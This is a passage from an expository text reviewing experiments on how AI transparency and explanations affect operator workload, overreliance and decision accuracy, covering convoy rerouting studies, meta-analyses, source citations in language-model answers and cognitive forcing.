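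Suppose a coordinator rates mental demand 80, effort 70, time pressure 60, performance 40, frustration 30 and physical demand 10, and chooses them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times when comparing them in pairs. The weighted score is 65, but the plain average of the six ratings is 48. Many researchers use the plain average because the comparisons take time and add little. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, but they warn that unreported differences between versions can undermine the results. They also mention critics who think the questionnaire's ease of use encourages people to apply it without asking what it measures.

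Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, combined the questionnaire with several other measures. Each has its own weakness.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | How demanding the whole task felt | A few seconds of hard reading may not affect the overall impression |
| Response time | How long a decision took | A quick decision may be easy or careless |
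| Performance on a second task | How much attention the main task left over | It shows little if the two tasks do not compete at the same moment |
| Pupil diameter | Mental effort as it happens | Pupils also respond to light and to interest |
| Length and number of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point) | How hard someone is searching or thinking | A long fixation may also mean daydreaming |

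These measures can give different results even when all of them are accurate. Someone with plenty of time can read an extra paragraph at a comfortable pace, so the response time rises but the rated workload does not. Someone with a deadline may have to read faster, which takes more effort, or may skip the paragraph. If they skip it, every measure would show no added time or effort, but only because they did not read the explanation.

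### Reasons for rerouting a convoy

Wright and colleagues studied the effects of adding reasons, and then a further detail, to an agent's advice. Sixty people, mostly students, each supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles through three missions of about half an hour. Six times per mission, the agent suggested a different route because of a possible hazard ahead, such as dense fog. Messages from a commander indicated whether the hazard was real or had cleared. Two of the six suggestions were wrong. Participants also had to watch the vehicles' cameras for threats and answer the commander's questions.

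One group saw only that the agent recommended a change. A second group also saw the reason, such as "Dense Fog". A third group saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the report.

| Average result | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
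| Decision time, in seconds | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Threats detected | 44.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 100 | 74.8 | 79.8 | 72.5 |
| Time pressure, from 0 to 100 | 55.5 | 61.8 | 45.8 |
| Frustration, from 0 to 100 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

Giving people the agent's reason cut wrong acceptances by about two thirds, with no measurable increase in workload or decision time. Six of the 20 people without reasons accepted all six wrong suggestions. This is consistent with the reason saving people some work. Everyone had the information needed to judge each suggestion, but those who weren't given a reason had to work out which hazard the agent was reacting to. People who knew it was the fog could look for the commander's message about fog.

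Adding the age of the report brought back most of the wrong acceptances. Wright and colleagues attribute this partly to too much information and partly to ambiguity. The workload ratings do not support the explanation that there was too much information, because the people with the most information reported the least time pressure and frustration. Those differences would not pass the researchers' strict threshold for comparing six items at once, but the ratings show no sign that the extra detail overloaded anyone.

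Ambiguity seems the better explanation. A user who reads "received six hours ago" cannot tell whether the fog is likely to have lifted or whether the agent has accounted for the delay, and so may defer to the agent. The low workload ratings could then be a bad sign, because they could mean that people had stopped checking.

The group that had the fewest wrong acceptances also rated the agent lowest on usability and trust. A designer who relied on user ratings would have removed the most helpful display.

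The evidence that reasons add no workload is weaker than it looks, because the simulation paused once participants had acknowledged a suggestion and resumed only when they had decided. Reading the reason did not compete with looking for threats, so the steady number of threats detected is a poor measure of how much effort the reading took.

The questionnaire had a similar problem. Each person made 18 decisions of about 8 seconds each, which took up a little over two minutes of a roughly ninety-minute session. Even a large increase in effort during those two minutes might not change how demanding the whole session felt. Eye tracking could have detected such an increase, and in an earlier study with the same kind of agent it revealed workload differences that a questionnaire missed. But only 12 people per group had complete eye data, and the researchers averaged it over whole missions. They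 found no significant differences in pupil size or fixations.

### When users know more about the situation

Wright and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 60 other people, who could also see possible hazards on the alternative route. The agent's reasons were longer because they covered both routes and how much weight each hazard carried.

| Average result | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
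|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Decision time, in seconds | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Overall NASA-TLX score | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |

This time, giving reasons did not significantly change how many wrong suggestions people accepted. They could already compare the two routes themselves, so an explanation had less to add. People given no reasons accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than in the first experiment, but rejected over four times as many right ones. The extra information seems to have made them more sceptical of the agent in general, and they chose slightly fewer correct routes overall.

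When the system gave reasons, users took about 1.7 seconds longer to decide and rated their workload 4 to 6 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, but they point in opposite directions, so measuring only one would give the wrong impression. The workload ratings are also imprecise. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that adding reasons could have lowered workload by as much as 12 points or raised it by as much as 4, so the results rule out a large increase but not a small one.

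The same display is also harder for some people to use than for others. In the first experiment, reasons without the age of the report helped people who were good at picturing objects in three dimensions more than they helped others. In the second, people who could hold less in working memory accepted more wrong suggestions, although memory explained only about 8 percent of the variation. A display that suits the average student may therefore be too much for some operators and unnecessary for others.

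### Choosing between plans for several vehicles

Extra detail had more encouraging results in other experiments. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues asked participants to direct several unmanned vehicles with help from an agent that offered a preferred plan and an alternative for every mission. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the agent's preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

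The simplest display showed only the plans. The next display added the agent's reasons, both in text and in a wheel whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The most detailed display also marked what the agent was uncertain about, for example by making a wedge transparent or stating that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

According to Bhaskara, participants correctly accepted the agent's plan 87 percent of the time when given reasons, about 11 points more than without them. Adding information about uncertainty raised this to 89 percent, but the further gain was not significant. Neither workload nor response time increased with the fuller displays. In earlier research, by contrast, better performance came with more work and slower responses, according to the abstract.

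Kimberly Stowers and her colleagues studied a similar agent, which managed vehicles defending a military base. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016) reports that performance rose when the display included uncertainty, but people seemed to find the system less usable. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) compared a basic display, one with reasons, and one with reasons and uncertainty. People made better decisions with the fuller displays and did not report significantly more workload, but they took longer to respond. The researchers think people needed the extra time to process the added information.

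The uncertainty messages in the 2016 study may have worked better than the age of the convoy reports because they were easier to act on. Bhaskara quotes one stating that nobody knows how long a search for a man will take and that the agent assumes he "will be found quickly". An operator who knows that the man is hiding can see at once that the assumption is wrong. A report's age does not show what the agent assumed. This explanation is only a guess, since the experiments also differed in their tasks, displays and participants. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which discusses two studies of transparency in supervisory control, warns that displaying uncertainty can reduce usability and trust.

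### A display that does the arithmetic

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) provides the clearest case of an explanation reducing workload. In the experiment, 131 students each completed 200 short missions, choosing between two unmanned vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Each mission gave these factors different weights, such as 80, 10 and 10 percent. Rain and other conditions could raise or lower a vehicle's scores. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time.

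For half of the missions, the display showed only how heavily the adviser weighted each factor. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the adviser rated better on each factor, with bar graphs of the adjusted scores and the conditions behind each adjustment. Students with the simpler display had to find the relevant conditions on the map and do the sums themselves.

Students rated their workload lower and made their correct decisions faster with the fuller display. The reduction in workload was small, less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Among earlier experiments with this type of task, one found lower workload with a fuller display and two found no difference.

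With the fuller display, the students accepted more of the right recommendations but did not reject more of the wrong ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the adviser in general. The display contained evidence of the adviser's mistakes. For example, if the adviser had overlooked the rain, the bar graph had no rain symbol. Students had to compare the graph with the map to notice this, but the graph made that comparison easy to skip. Their workload may therefore have fallen partly because they checked less. The rescue robot's column of weights could likewise reduce the coordinator's workload while making a bad input easier to miss.

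### Ship navigators and people who only watch

Most of these participants were students, but van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 nautical navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*. The navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous system that steers a ship clear of other vessels and shallow water. They saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with four displays that differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

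The navigators understood the situation better with fuller displays and did not report more mental workload. They did report more in complex traffic, so the measure could detect at least one real difference. The lack of an increase from the explanations is therefore more convincing than in the convoy experiments, where nothing comparable showed that the questionnaire could detect an increase.

Complex traffic usually made the situation harder for the navigators to understand, but with the fuller displays it did not reduce their comprehension of the system's reasoning. The explanations therefore helped in difficult cases, where they might have been too much to take in. But the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in applying the results where time is critical.

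Explanations may help less when people only monitor a system. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students monitor a simulated ground robot on a display and answer questions about what it was doing. One group saw the robot's current status. Another also saw the areas that would help or hinder it, and a third saw projections and uncertainty as well. The researchers expected the fuller displays to improve awareness of the situation and increase workload, but found no significant effect on either. The students had no recommendation to accept or reject, so the explanations could not save them the work of judging one.

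A systematic review of 17 controlled experiments found that greater transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. The review did not reach the same conclusion for people who only monitored the agent. Results also varied with the task, the type of agent, and how closely designers had integrated the explanation with the main display. Pilots in the Emergency Landing Planner study, who responded to proposals, also reported no significant increase in workload.

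### Why two meta-analyses seem to disagree

A review of this kind describes the general direction of the results. A meta-analysis also converts the results to a common scale and averages them. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens among the reviews indicating that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

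Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, is more sceptical. She began her work because she saw shortcomings in the existing narrative reviews. In one analysis, she combined ten studies of task performance and could not establish that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies. Transparency may still have a benefit, because ten studies with widely varying results can leave it unclear whether the average effect is positive, zero or negative.

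The result can also depend on which outcome is measured, as the convoy experiments show. "Accuracy of automation use" concerns whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice, while "task performance" can include much else that a user does. The table converts some of the convoy results to a common scale by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. A positive number here means an improvement over the group without reasons.

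| Outcome | Display | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong suggestions accepted | Reason | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Fewer wrong suggestions accepted | Reason and age of report | 0.26 | −0.35 |
| More correct route choices | Reason | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| More threats detected | Reason | 0.05 | |

A reviewer could report any of these seven figures as "the effect of transparency" on performance. They would find a large benefit if they included only the first experiment and counted wrong acceptances with the simpler reason, but little benefit or even some harm if they used the fullest display or included the second experiment.

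The two meta-analyses do not necessarily contradict each other, because they address different outcomes and may well draw on different studies. A designer can learn more from asking which kind of task resembles their own than from either average. An explanation that helps when users don't know the agent's reasons may do nothing when they can easily judge the advice themselves.

### Deadlines

Several of these studies found that people took longer with fuller explanations but did not feel they were working harder. The airport officers who used the richer version of Facewise also took longer to respond. Whether the delay matters depends on how often people have to decide. In the convoy experiments, a suggestion arrived about every five minutes, so an extra 1.7 seconds was trivial. If a suggestion arrived every ten seconds, the same delay would take up 17 percent of the operator's time.

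Neither the convoy experiments nor the 2024 experiment with 200 missions compared short and long time limits to find out when people begin to skip the explanation. Convoy participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, which all of them did, and then unlimited time to decide. Participants in the 2024 experiment had 25 seconds for the whole decision. The evidence that reasons do not add workload comes largely from people who had enough time to read them.

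This leaves designers of urgent systems to judge what a user can read. Chen and colleagues suggest that a hurried operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. That is reasonable when the system is working normally, but it would not help an operator whose ground sensors are compromised. The display could instead show that operator "Without the ground sensors, no team", which takes no longer to read than most forecasts of the outcome.

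### Asking a language model instead of reading a dashboard

Language models can also reduce reading, because users can ask for the facts they need instead of searching for them. Figliè and colleagues tested this with 134 people who make decisions in industry. Each person used either a conventional dashboard of charts and tables or a chat with a language model that could answer questions about the same kind of operational data. They did three tasks, each more complex than the last because it required finding and combining more pieces of information.

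People who used the chat reported less mental workload overall and finished the less demanding tasks faster. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither method led to consistently more accurate decisions, and people did not prefer the chat as the only basis for later decisions. Participants' self-rated skill with data did not reliably change the results.

One likely reason is that a chat provides information one answer at a time. That suits a question such as "Which machine stopped most often?" But someone comparing six machines on four measures must remember earlier answers or scroll back to them, while a dashboard shows all 24 figures at once. Figliè and colleagues draw on cognitive fit theory, the idea that people solve problems more easily when the form of the information suits the task. They recommend combining a chat with a visual overview and evidence users can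 verify.

This experiment compared ways of getting information, not explanations of a machine's decision, so it does not show that a model's written reasons reduce workload. They may increase it. Readers in Bhambri and colleagues' study found DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning much more demanding than a short derivation. A chat may also feel easier because the model has done the searching and selecting, which leaves the user less able to notice what it missed.

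### Ways to reduce the effort

Putting the reason where the user is already looking can save effort. The rescue robot could outline in orange every zone on the map that depends on the ground sensors. A coordinator who knew about the attack would then see which zones were doubtful without opening a separate window. The review of 17 experiments recommends considering this kind of integration, because the results varied with how well the displays did it.

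The experiments offer some indirect support. The students who became faster saw the adjusted scores as bars beside the table they used to compare the vehicles. The convoy's supervisors had to read text in a separate window, and those with longer messages were, if anything, slower. But the tasks differed in too many other ways to tell how much placement mattered. A direct test would compare the same reasons shown on the map and in a separate window. Maps also have limited space. Orange outlines work for five zones, but a map that used a different colour or symbol for every source would soon be hard to read.

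Another option is to give details only on request, as MYCIN did. Users then do not have to read explanations they do not need, and the chat experiment suggests that asking for information can feel like less work than searching for it, at least for simple questions. But users have to know when to ask. Lyons's operator, for example, would have no reason to ask about the ground sensors if they had not heard about the attack.

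A system might solve this by signalling when users should check its advice more closely. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested such a signal by telling about half of the students, on each mission, whether the adviser was "highly" (90 percent) or "somewhat" (60 percent) confident. Students put more effort into the cases where confidence was lower, taking longer, reporting more workload and rejecting more of the wrong advice.

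However, the students also rejected more of the right advice, and were no better at telling right from wrong advice than when confidence was high. The fuller explanation did not change this. The signal had moved their effort to the right missions but had mostly made them more suspicious. Overall, students who saw the signal did no better than those who did not, and their workload was about the same. The researchers suggest that the signal might help more when people have another task to do at the same time, as in some earlier studies of graded alarms.

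A sensible compromise for the rescue robot would be to keep one line on the screen about the sources that could reverse the decision. The column of weights could appear when the coordinator selects a zone, and the images and sensor readings could be one step beyond that. These experiments did not test this arrangement directly, but it does not depend entirely on the user to suspect a problem.

Teaching users the general logic beforehand leaves them less to read later. If a ten-minute lesson on how the robot combines its sources saves 5 seconds of reading per recommendation, the time saved equals the length of the lesson after 120 recommendations. Lyons recommended such training for the analytical model, and the air traffic controllers in the European project that Zou and Borst describe thought explanations would be more useful in training than at work.

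These studies offer little direct evidence that training reduces workload, because the researchers trained every participant. Convoy participants spent about an hour and a half learning the display and had to score 90 percent on a test. The students in the 2024 experiment watched a 20-minute presentation and completed 20 practice missions without the adviser. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to give the same display to people with different amounts of training.

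Training cannot replace explanations of particular cases, such as why zone 3 needs a team today. If engineers later change the rule for combining the sources, a well-trained operator may keep using the old rule, having less reason than a novice to look up the current one.

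## Whether explanations lead to better decisions

A coordinator who has time to read an explanation and understands it may still send teams to the wrong zones. Researchers usually test whether explanations improve decisions by comparing how often people decide correctly with and without them. This comparison can mislead because an explanation may only make people agree with the system more often, which helps them when its advice is right and harms them when it is wrong.

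In the invented figures below, a coordinator decides 100 times whether to send a team. The last two columns show how many of these decisions are correct with a robot that is right 80 times and with one that is right only 40 times.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions, robot right 80 times | Correct decisions, robot right 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 percent | 50 percent | 66 | 58 |
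| Explanation that persuades | 80 percent | 40 percent | 72 | 56 |
| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 70 percent | 70 percent | 70 | 70 |

With the more accurate robot, the coordinator makes the most correct decisions after reading the persuasive explanation, but also catches the fewest mistakes. Always following that robot's advice would do better still, with 80 correct decisions. With the less accurate robot, the persuasive explanation makes the coordinator's decisions slightly worse, and always following the advice would result in only 40 correct decisions. Researchers therefore have to report separately how people respond to right advice, how they respond to wrong advice, and how accurate the system is by itself.

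When outcomes are uncertain, a bad result does not by itself show that the decision was wrong. The robot should send a team to a zone with a 37 percent chance of an emergency, but in 63 out of 100 such zones the team will find nothing. A researcher who judged by outcomes would count each of those 63 decisions as overreliance. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that reliance should instead be judged by whether the person had good reason at the time to expect the system to do better than they would. This is fairer, but it requires an estimate of how well the person and the system would each do, so most experiments still count outcomes. The problem is smaller in tasks with a definite answer, such as finding the way out of a maze.

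### Pilots who checked less

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues (2016) recorded what pilots looked up before they accepted a machine's advice. The study's flight planner used the same method as the Emergency Landing Planner. Twelve commercial pilots each played a ground dispatcher who had to divert six aircraft under time pressure, in six scenarios.

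As in the experiment with that planner, one display added the chance of a successful landing to the recommendation, and a fuller one also gave the reasons. With every display, the pilots could open the weather broadcasts and approach charts used for the recommendation, or have the planner evaluate other airports.

Trust was lowest with the recommendation alone and highest with the reasons. Pilots who saw only the recommendation opened the weather or the charts for more than 60 percent of the aircraft, compared with between 28 and 44 percent with the fuller displays. Adding the reasons did not significantly change how often pilots checked, so they seem to have relied on the single figure instead of checking.

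The pilots spent their remaining effort sensibly, since someone with six aircraft to land cannot investigate everything and should focus on those in most danger. When the best available landing was risky, they looked at other options for about three quarters of the aircraft, whichever display they had. When it was safe, they did so for 74 percent of the aircraft without the figure, but only 37 or 38 percent with it.

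The experiment does not show whether the missing checks were dangerous, because the planner's recommendation was always the best available by its own estimate. By that measure, the pilots lost nothing by accepting it. But suppose the planner uses an out-of-date weather report for 20 diversions in every 1,000. Pilots who look up the weather 63 percent of the time would leave about 7 of those reports unchecked, and pilots who look it up 31 percent of the time would leave about 14. They could not spot the problem from the landing probability, because the planner would have calculated it from the same old report.

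Less checking is helpful when the check would only repeat work the system has done properly, but dangerous when the check was the only independent look at the system's inputs. Checking was also laborious in this study. The pilots' most common request was for fewer menus, and many wanted the weather and charts to appear beside the recommendation. With such a display, pilots might have kept making some of the checks that the probability replaced.

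Fuller explanations did not have a statistically significant effect on how much pilots agreed with the planner, although the paper's abstract suggests that they also increased agreement. Agreement was between 73 and 95 percent throughout, so it had little room to rise.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Many early experiments that found a benefit from explanations used AI systems far more accurate than their users. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several. In one, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and about 75 percent of the time with an AI system that gave explanations. The system alone was right 87 percent of the time. Such a result cannot show whether the explanations helped people think or just made them more likely to follow the system.

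Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of an average person. Their participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people used each version of the system. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

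With beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89 percent, better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. People who also saw highlights reached 88 percent. In all three tasks, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the confidence figure.

For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference the averages don't show. For book reviews, the explanation helped even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned from them to be careful.

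The AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than current ones, but the logic questions are less dated. One of the researchers wrote a plausible argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, and users of modern language models may also encounter fluent arguments for wrong answers.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) separately measures how often people give up their own wrong answer for right advice and how often they keep their own right answer against wrong advice. When explanations included examples, people switched to right advice more often than when explanations listed important features, but they kept their own right answers less often than when they had no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with ranges from about 1 point or less to 25 points or more.

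*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses that are no more encouraging. One found that AI advice improved performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further. The other, by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024, covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and including explanations made no significant difference. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations rarely matter, or that they help in some tasks and do harm in others.

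### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that whether explanations help depends on the task. A person given a recommendation can accept it, check it, or do the task alone. They have little reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as long as doing the task. For example, checking an argument about a logic question requires reading the question and thinking it through, which is most of the work of answering it.

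They tested this with mazes that had four exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. For half of the 340 people in the first study, the AI also highlighted its path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not measurably change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes, 50 squares on each side, it reduced this overreliance. Following the line saves a lot of searching in a large maze, but people can solve a small one almost as quickly as they can follow the line. The researchers had also expected an effect in the medium mazes, so their theory did not correctly predict the maze size at which the path would start to help.

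The second study used the same mazes, but the AI described the path in words, such as "left, left, up, right". This was no better than no explanation, even in large mazes, because people had to trace the directions themselves. In the third study, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw that version, but the direction of the effect fits the other results. In a fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

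These experiments are good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make. But their design favoured explanations, because each wrong answer came with a flaw anyone could recognise, such as a line crossing a wall. Errors with no visible sign, such as an outdated satellite image, are harder to spot.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI claims that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia. The reader can verify the claim immediately. Now suppose the AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can see what influenced the AI, but still has to read to the end of the review to find out that the answer is wrong.

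Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the explanation didn't allow verification, and the team didn't outperform both of its members. In the remaining three, the team did outperform both, but it also did so without explanations. These results fit the claim closely, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification themselves, after the results were known. The maze experiments are better evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied how hard it was to check the AI's answer.

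For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness much less important than verifiability. If a path leads through the maze to the exit, it does not matter whether the AI found the exit that way. This seems right whenever users can check the answer. The rescue coordinator cannot, because nothing on the screen can prove that there is an emergency in zone 3. They can only judge how good the evidence is, and for that they need to know which sources the robot actually used. Faithfulness therefore matters most for decisions that users cannot verify, which include most forecasts, many diagnoses, and loan decisions.

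### Showing what each source concluded

Mishra and colleagues tested something close to analytical transparency. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 judged each price three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details, and once from both together. Half the participants saw only the overall verdict, and the other half also saw the verdict from each source. Within each half, some people also saw written reasons.

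The overall verdict was right for 12 of the 16 listings. The researchers chose the listings so that it was right equally often whether the two sources agreed or disagreed. The table shows the effect of showing the separate verdicts.

| Listings | Separate verdicts | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Hidden | 69.8 percent | 41.9 percent |
| All | Shown | 74.7 percent | 35.8 percent |
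| Sources agreed | Hidden | 70.8 percent | 37.5 percent |
| Sources agreed | Shown | 80.0 percent | 25.0 percent |
| Sources disagreed | Hidden | 68.8 percent | 46.2 percent |
| Sources disagreed | Shown | 69.4 percent | 46.7 percent |

People accepted the advice more often when they saw that the sources agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement did not change their behavior. Mishra and colleagues had instead expected a visible conflict to prompt people to look more closely.

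Written reasons raised the rate at which people followed right advice by about the same amount, from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The rate at which they rejected wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, which could be due to chance. People with neither separate verdicts nor reasons made the correct decision 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.9 percent for people with both. Every group would have done better by always following the AI's advice, which was right 75 percent of the time. These results show the same pattern as the persuasive explanation in the invented table.

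Treating agreement as confirmation is reasonable when the sources are independent. Here, the same model produced both verdicts and was given the asking price each time, so they were not fully independent. Participants were not told whether agreement meant anything, and they never learned which of their decisions were correct. The same display might serve people better in a system whose sources are independent.

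The display also did not show how the AI weighed the photographs against the technical details, the step that matters most when sources conflict. As in a removal test, participants learned what the AI would have concluded from each source alone. The written reasons supported each of these verdicts but did not explain why the two differed. The display could not give a rule for combining them, because the model had made its overall judgement separately, from all the information.

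So the experiment gives reason for caution about listing the sources' conclusions and leaving users to work out the rest. It does not show that an account of the whole analysis would fail in the same way. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict implies about reliability. Neither idea has been tested yet. The first also has a drawback, because users would soon learn that the sources agree whenever the verdicts are not shown.

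### Sources and reasons from language models

Language models often give users both reasons and links to documents, and the two seem to affect decisions differently. In a 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues examined explanations, sources and inconsistencies in answers from a language model. According to Mishra and colleagues, the explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves.

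*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in an experiment relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources. The researchers had chosen sources with correct information, but participants opened a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time, so the names of the sites may explain much of the effect. Explanations and sources may also discourage further questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that Kim and colleagues found users less willing to ask a follow-up question when an answer came with either one.

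An unopened link can reassure people without good reason. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less, but opening them may not have lowered trust, since people who are already suspicious may be more likely to look.

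Warren and colleagues made the documents easier to consult by putting them in the same window as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants considered eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, the AI gave a verdict and a certainty figure, and participants could open two documents with one click. One group saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

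| What people saw besides the documents | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8 percent | 35.5 percent | 83 percent |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1 percent | 39.5 percent | 57 percent |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4 percent | 32.1 percent | 55 percent |

Far more people opened the documents than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which fits the idea that people check when checking takes little effort. Those who saw written reasons opened fewer of them, much as the pilots with fuller displays looked up less weather information. This time some of the advice was wrong, so the researchers could test whether checking less did harm. They found no significant difference between the groups in how often people used wrong verdicts.

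Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people judge an AI's output and may prevent explanations from causing overreliance. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without them. Participants were probably also more cautious than they would be at work, because the AI was wrong about half of the claims and they could choose "do more research" without having to do any.

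People can also read a document and still misjudge it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants looked for other signs of quality. They gave more credit to documents with statistics, although false documents can contain statistics too.

A displayed chain of thought gives reasons without sources, unless the model adds some. The students who looked for planted mistakes in school mathematics could check such text by doing the calculations themselves. Someone who asks a model whether two drugs are safe together cannot check the answer that way and needs a document that settles the question, so a link to the relevant paragraph is probably more useful to them than another page of reasoning.

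### Making people think first

If explanations tend to make people agree with a system, designers can try to make users think before agreeing. They can have users record their own answer before seeing the machine's, or make them wait for its advice. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing. In the experiments on apartment prices, the harm from seeing the model's formula disappeared when people estimated each price first.

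Buçinca and colleagues tested several such measures in 2021. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted both wrong and right advice less often. As in the first convoy experiment, they performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

Having to answer first can lead people to reject a lot of good advice. Suppose it reduces the share of right advice that the coordinator with the persuasive explanation follows from 80 to 70 percent, and increases the share of wrong advice they reject from 40 to 60 percent. Because the robot is right 80 times in 100, the coordinator would catch 4 more mistakes but turn down 8 more correct recommendations, and so make fewer correct decisions overall. The measure is worthwhile only if catching a mistake is worth more than twice as much as following a good recommendation.

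That depends on what the robot recommends. When it wrongly advises against sending a team, catching the mistake prevents a missed emergency, which is twice as bad as a needless dispatch. With these figures, the measure would do as much good as harm on such advice, before counting the coordinator's time. When the robot recommends sending a team, catching a mistake prevents only a needless dispatch, while wrongly rejecting the advice causes a missed emergency, so thinking first would do four times as much harm as good. If designers use the measure at all, they should use it on advice against sending a team.

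Another remedy is evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against every option and recommends none. Fok and Weld think this may stop people from fixing on the first answer they see, but they warn that such measures take more effort and time.

Bansal and colleagues tested a milder version, in which the AI made a recommendation but also explained its second choice. In their pilot study with beer reviews, this reduced both the harm when the AI was wrong and the benefit when it was right. They then explained the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. People became less willing to follow the AI in those cases but were no more accurate overall. A person who rejects an answer still has to identify the right one, and an argument for each side may not help them find it.

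People also lose patience with frequent interruptions. Pang and colleagues designed an editable display of a model's reasoning, partly to make users question the model's assumptions. An early prototype stopped at every step for the user to confirm, which demanded too much attention. The final version stops only where the model needs information from the user, and users can skip the question.

The rescue robot could also be selective about when it asks for the coordinator's own view. If the coordinator needs 30 seconds to form a view of a zone, doing so for 100 recommendations takes 50 minutes, while doing so only for the 10 zones where losing one group of sources would reverse the decision takes 5 minutes. But this selection relies on the robot's own figures, and Bansal and colleagues point out that people also have to find the mistakes an AI makes with high confidence. If tampered sensors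 reported that a zone was safe, the robot might rate it so far below the threshold that it never asked the coordinator about it. Adding a few zones chosen at random would give the coordinator some chance of catching such an error, and each would take another 30 seconds.
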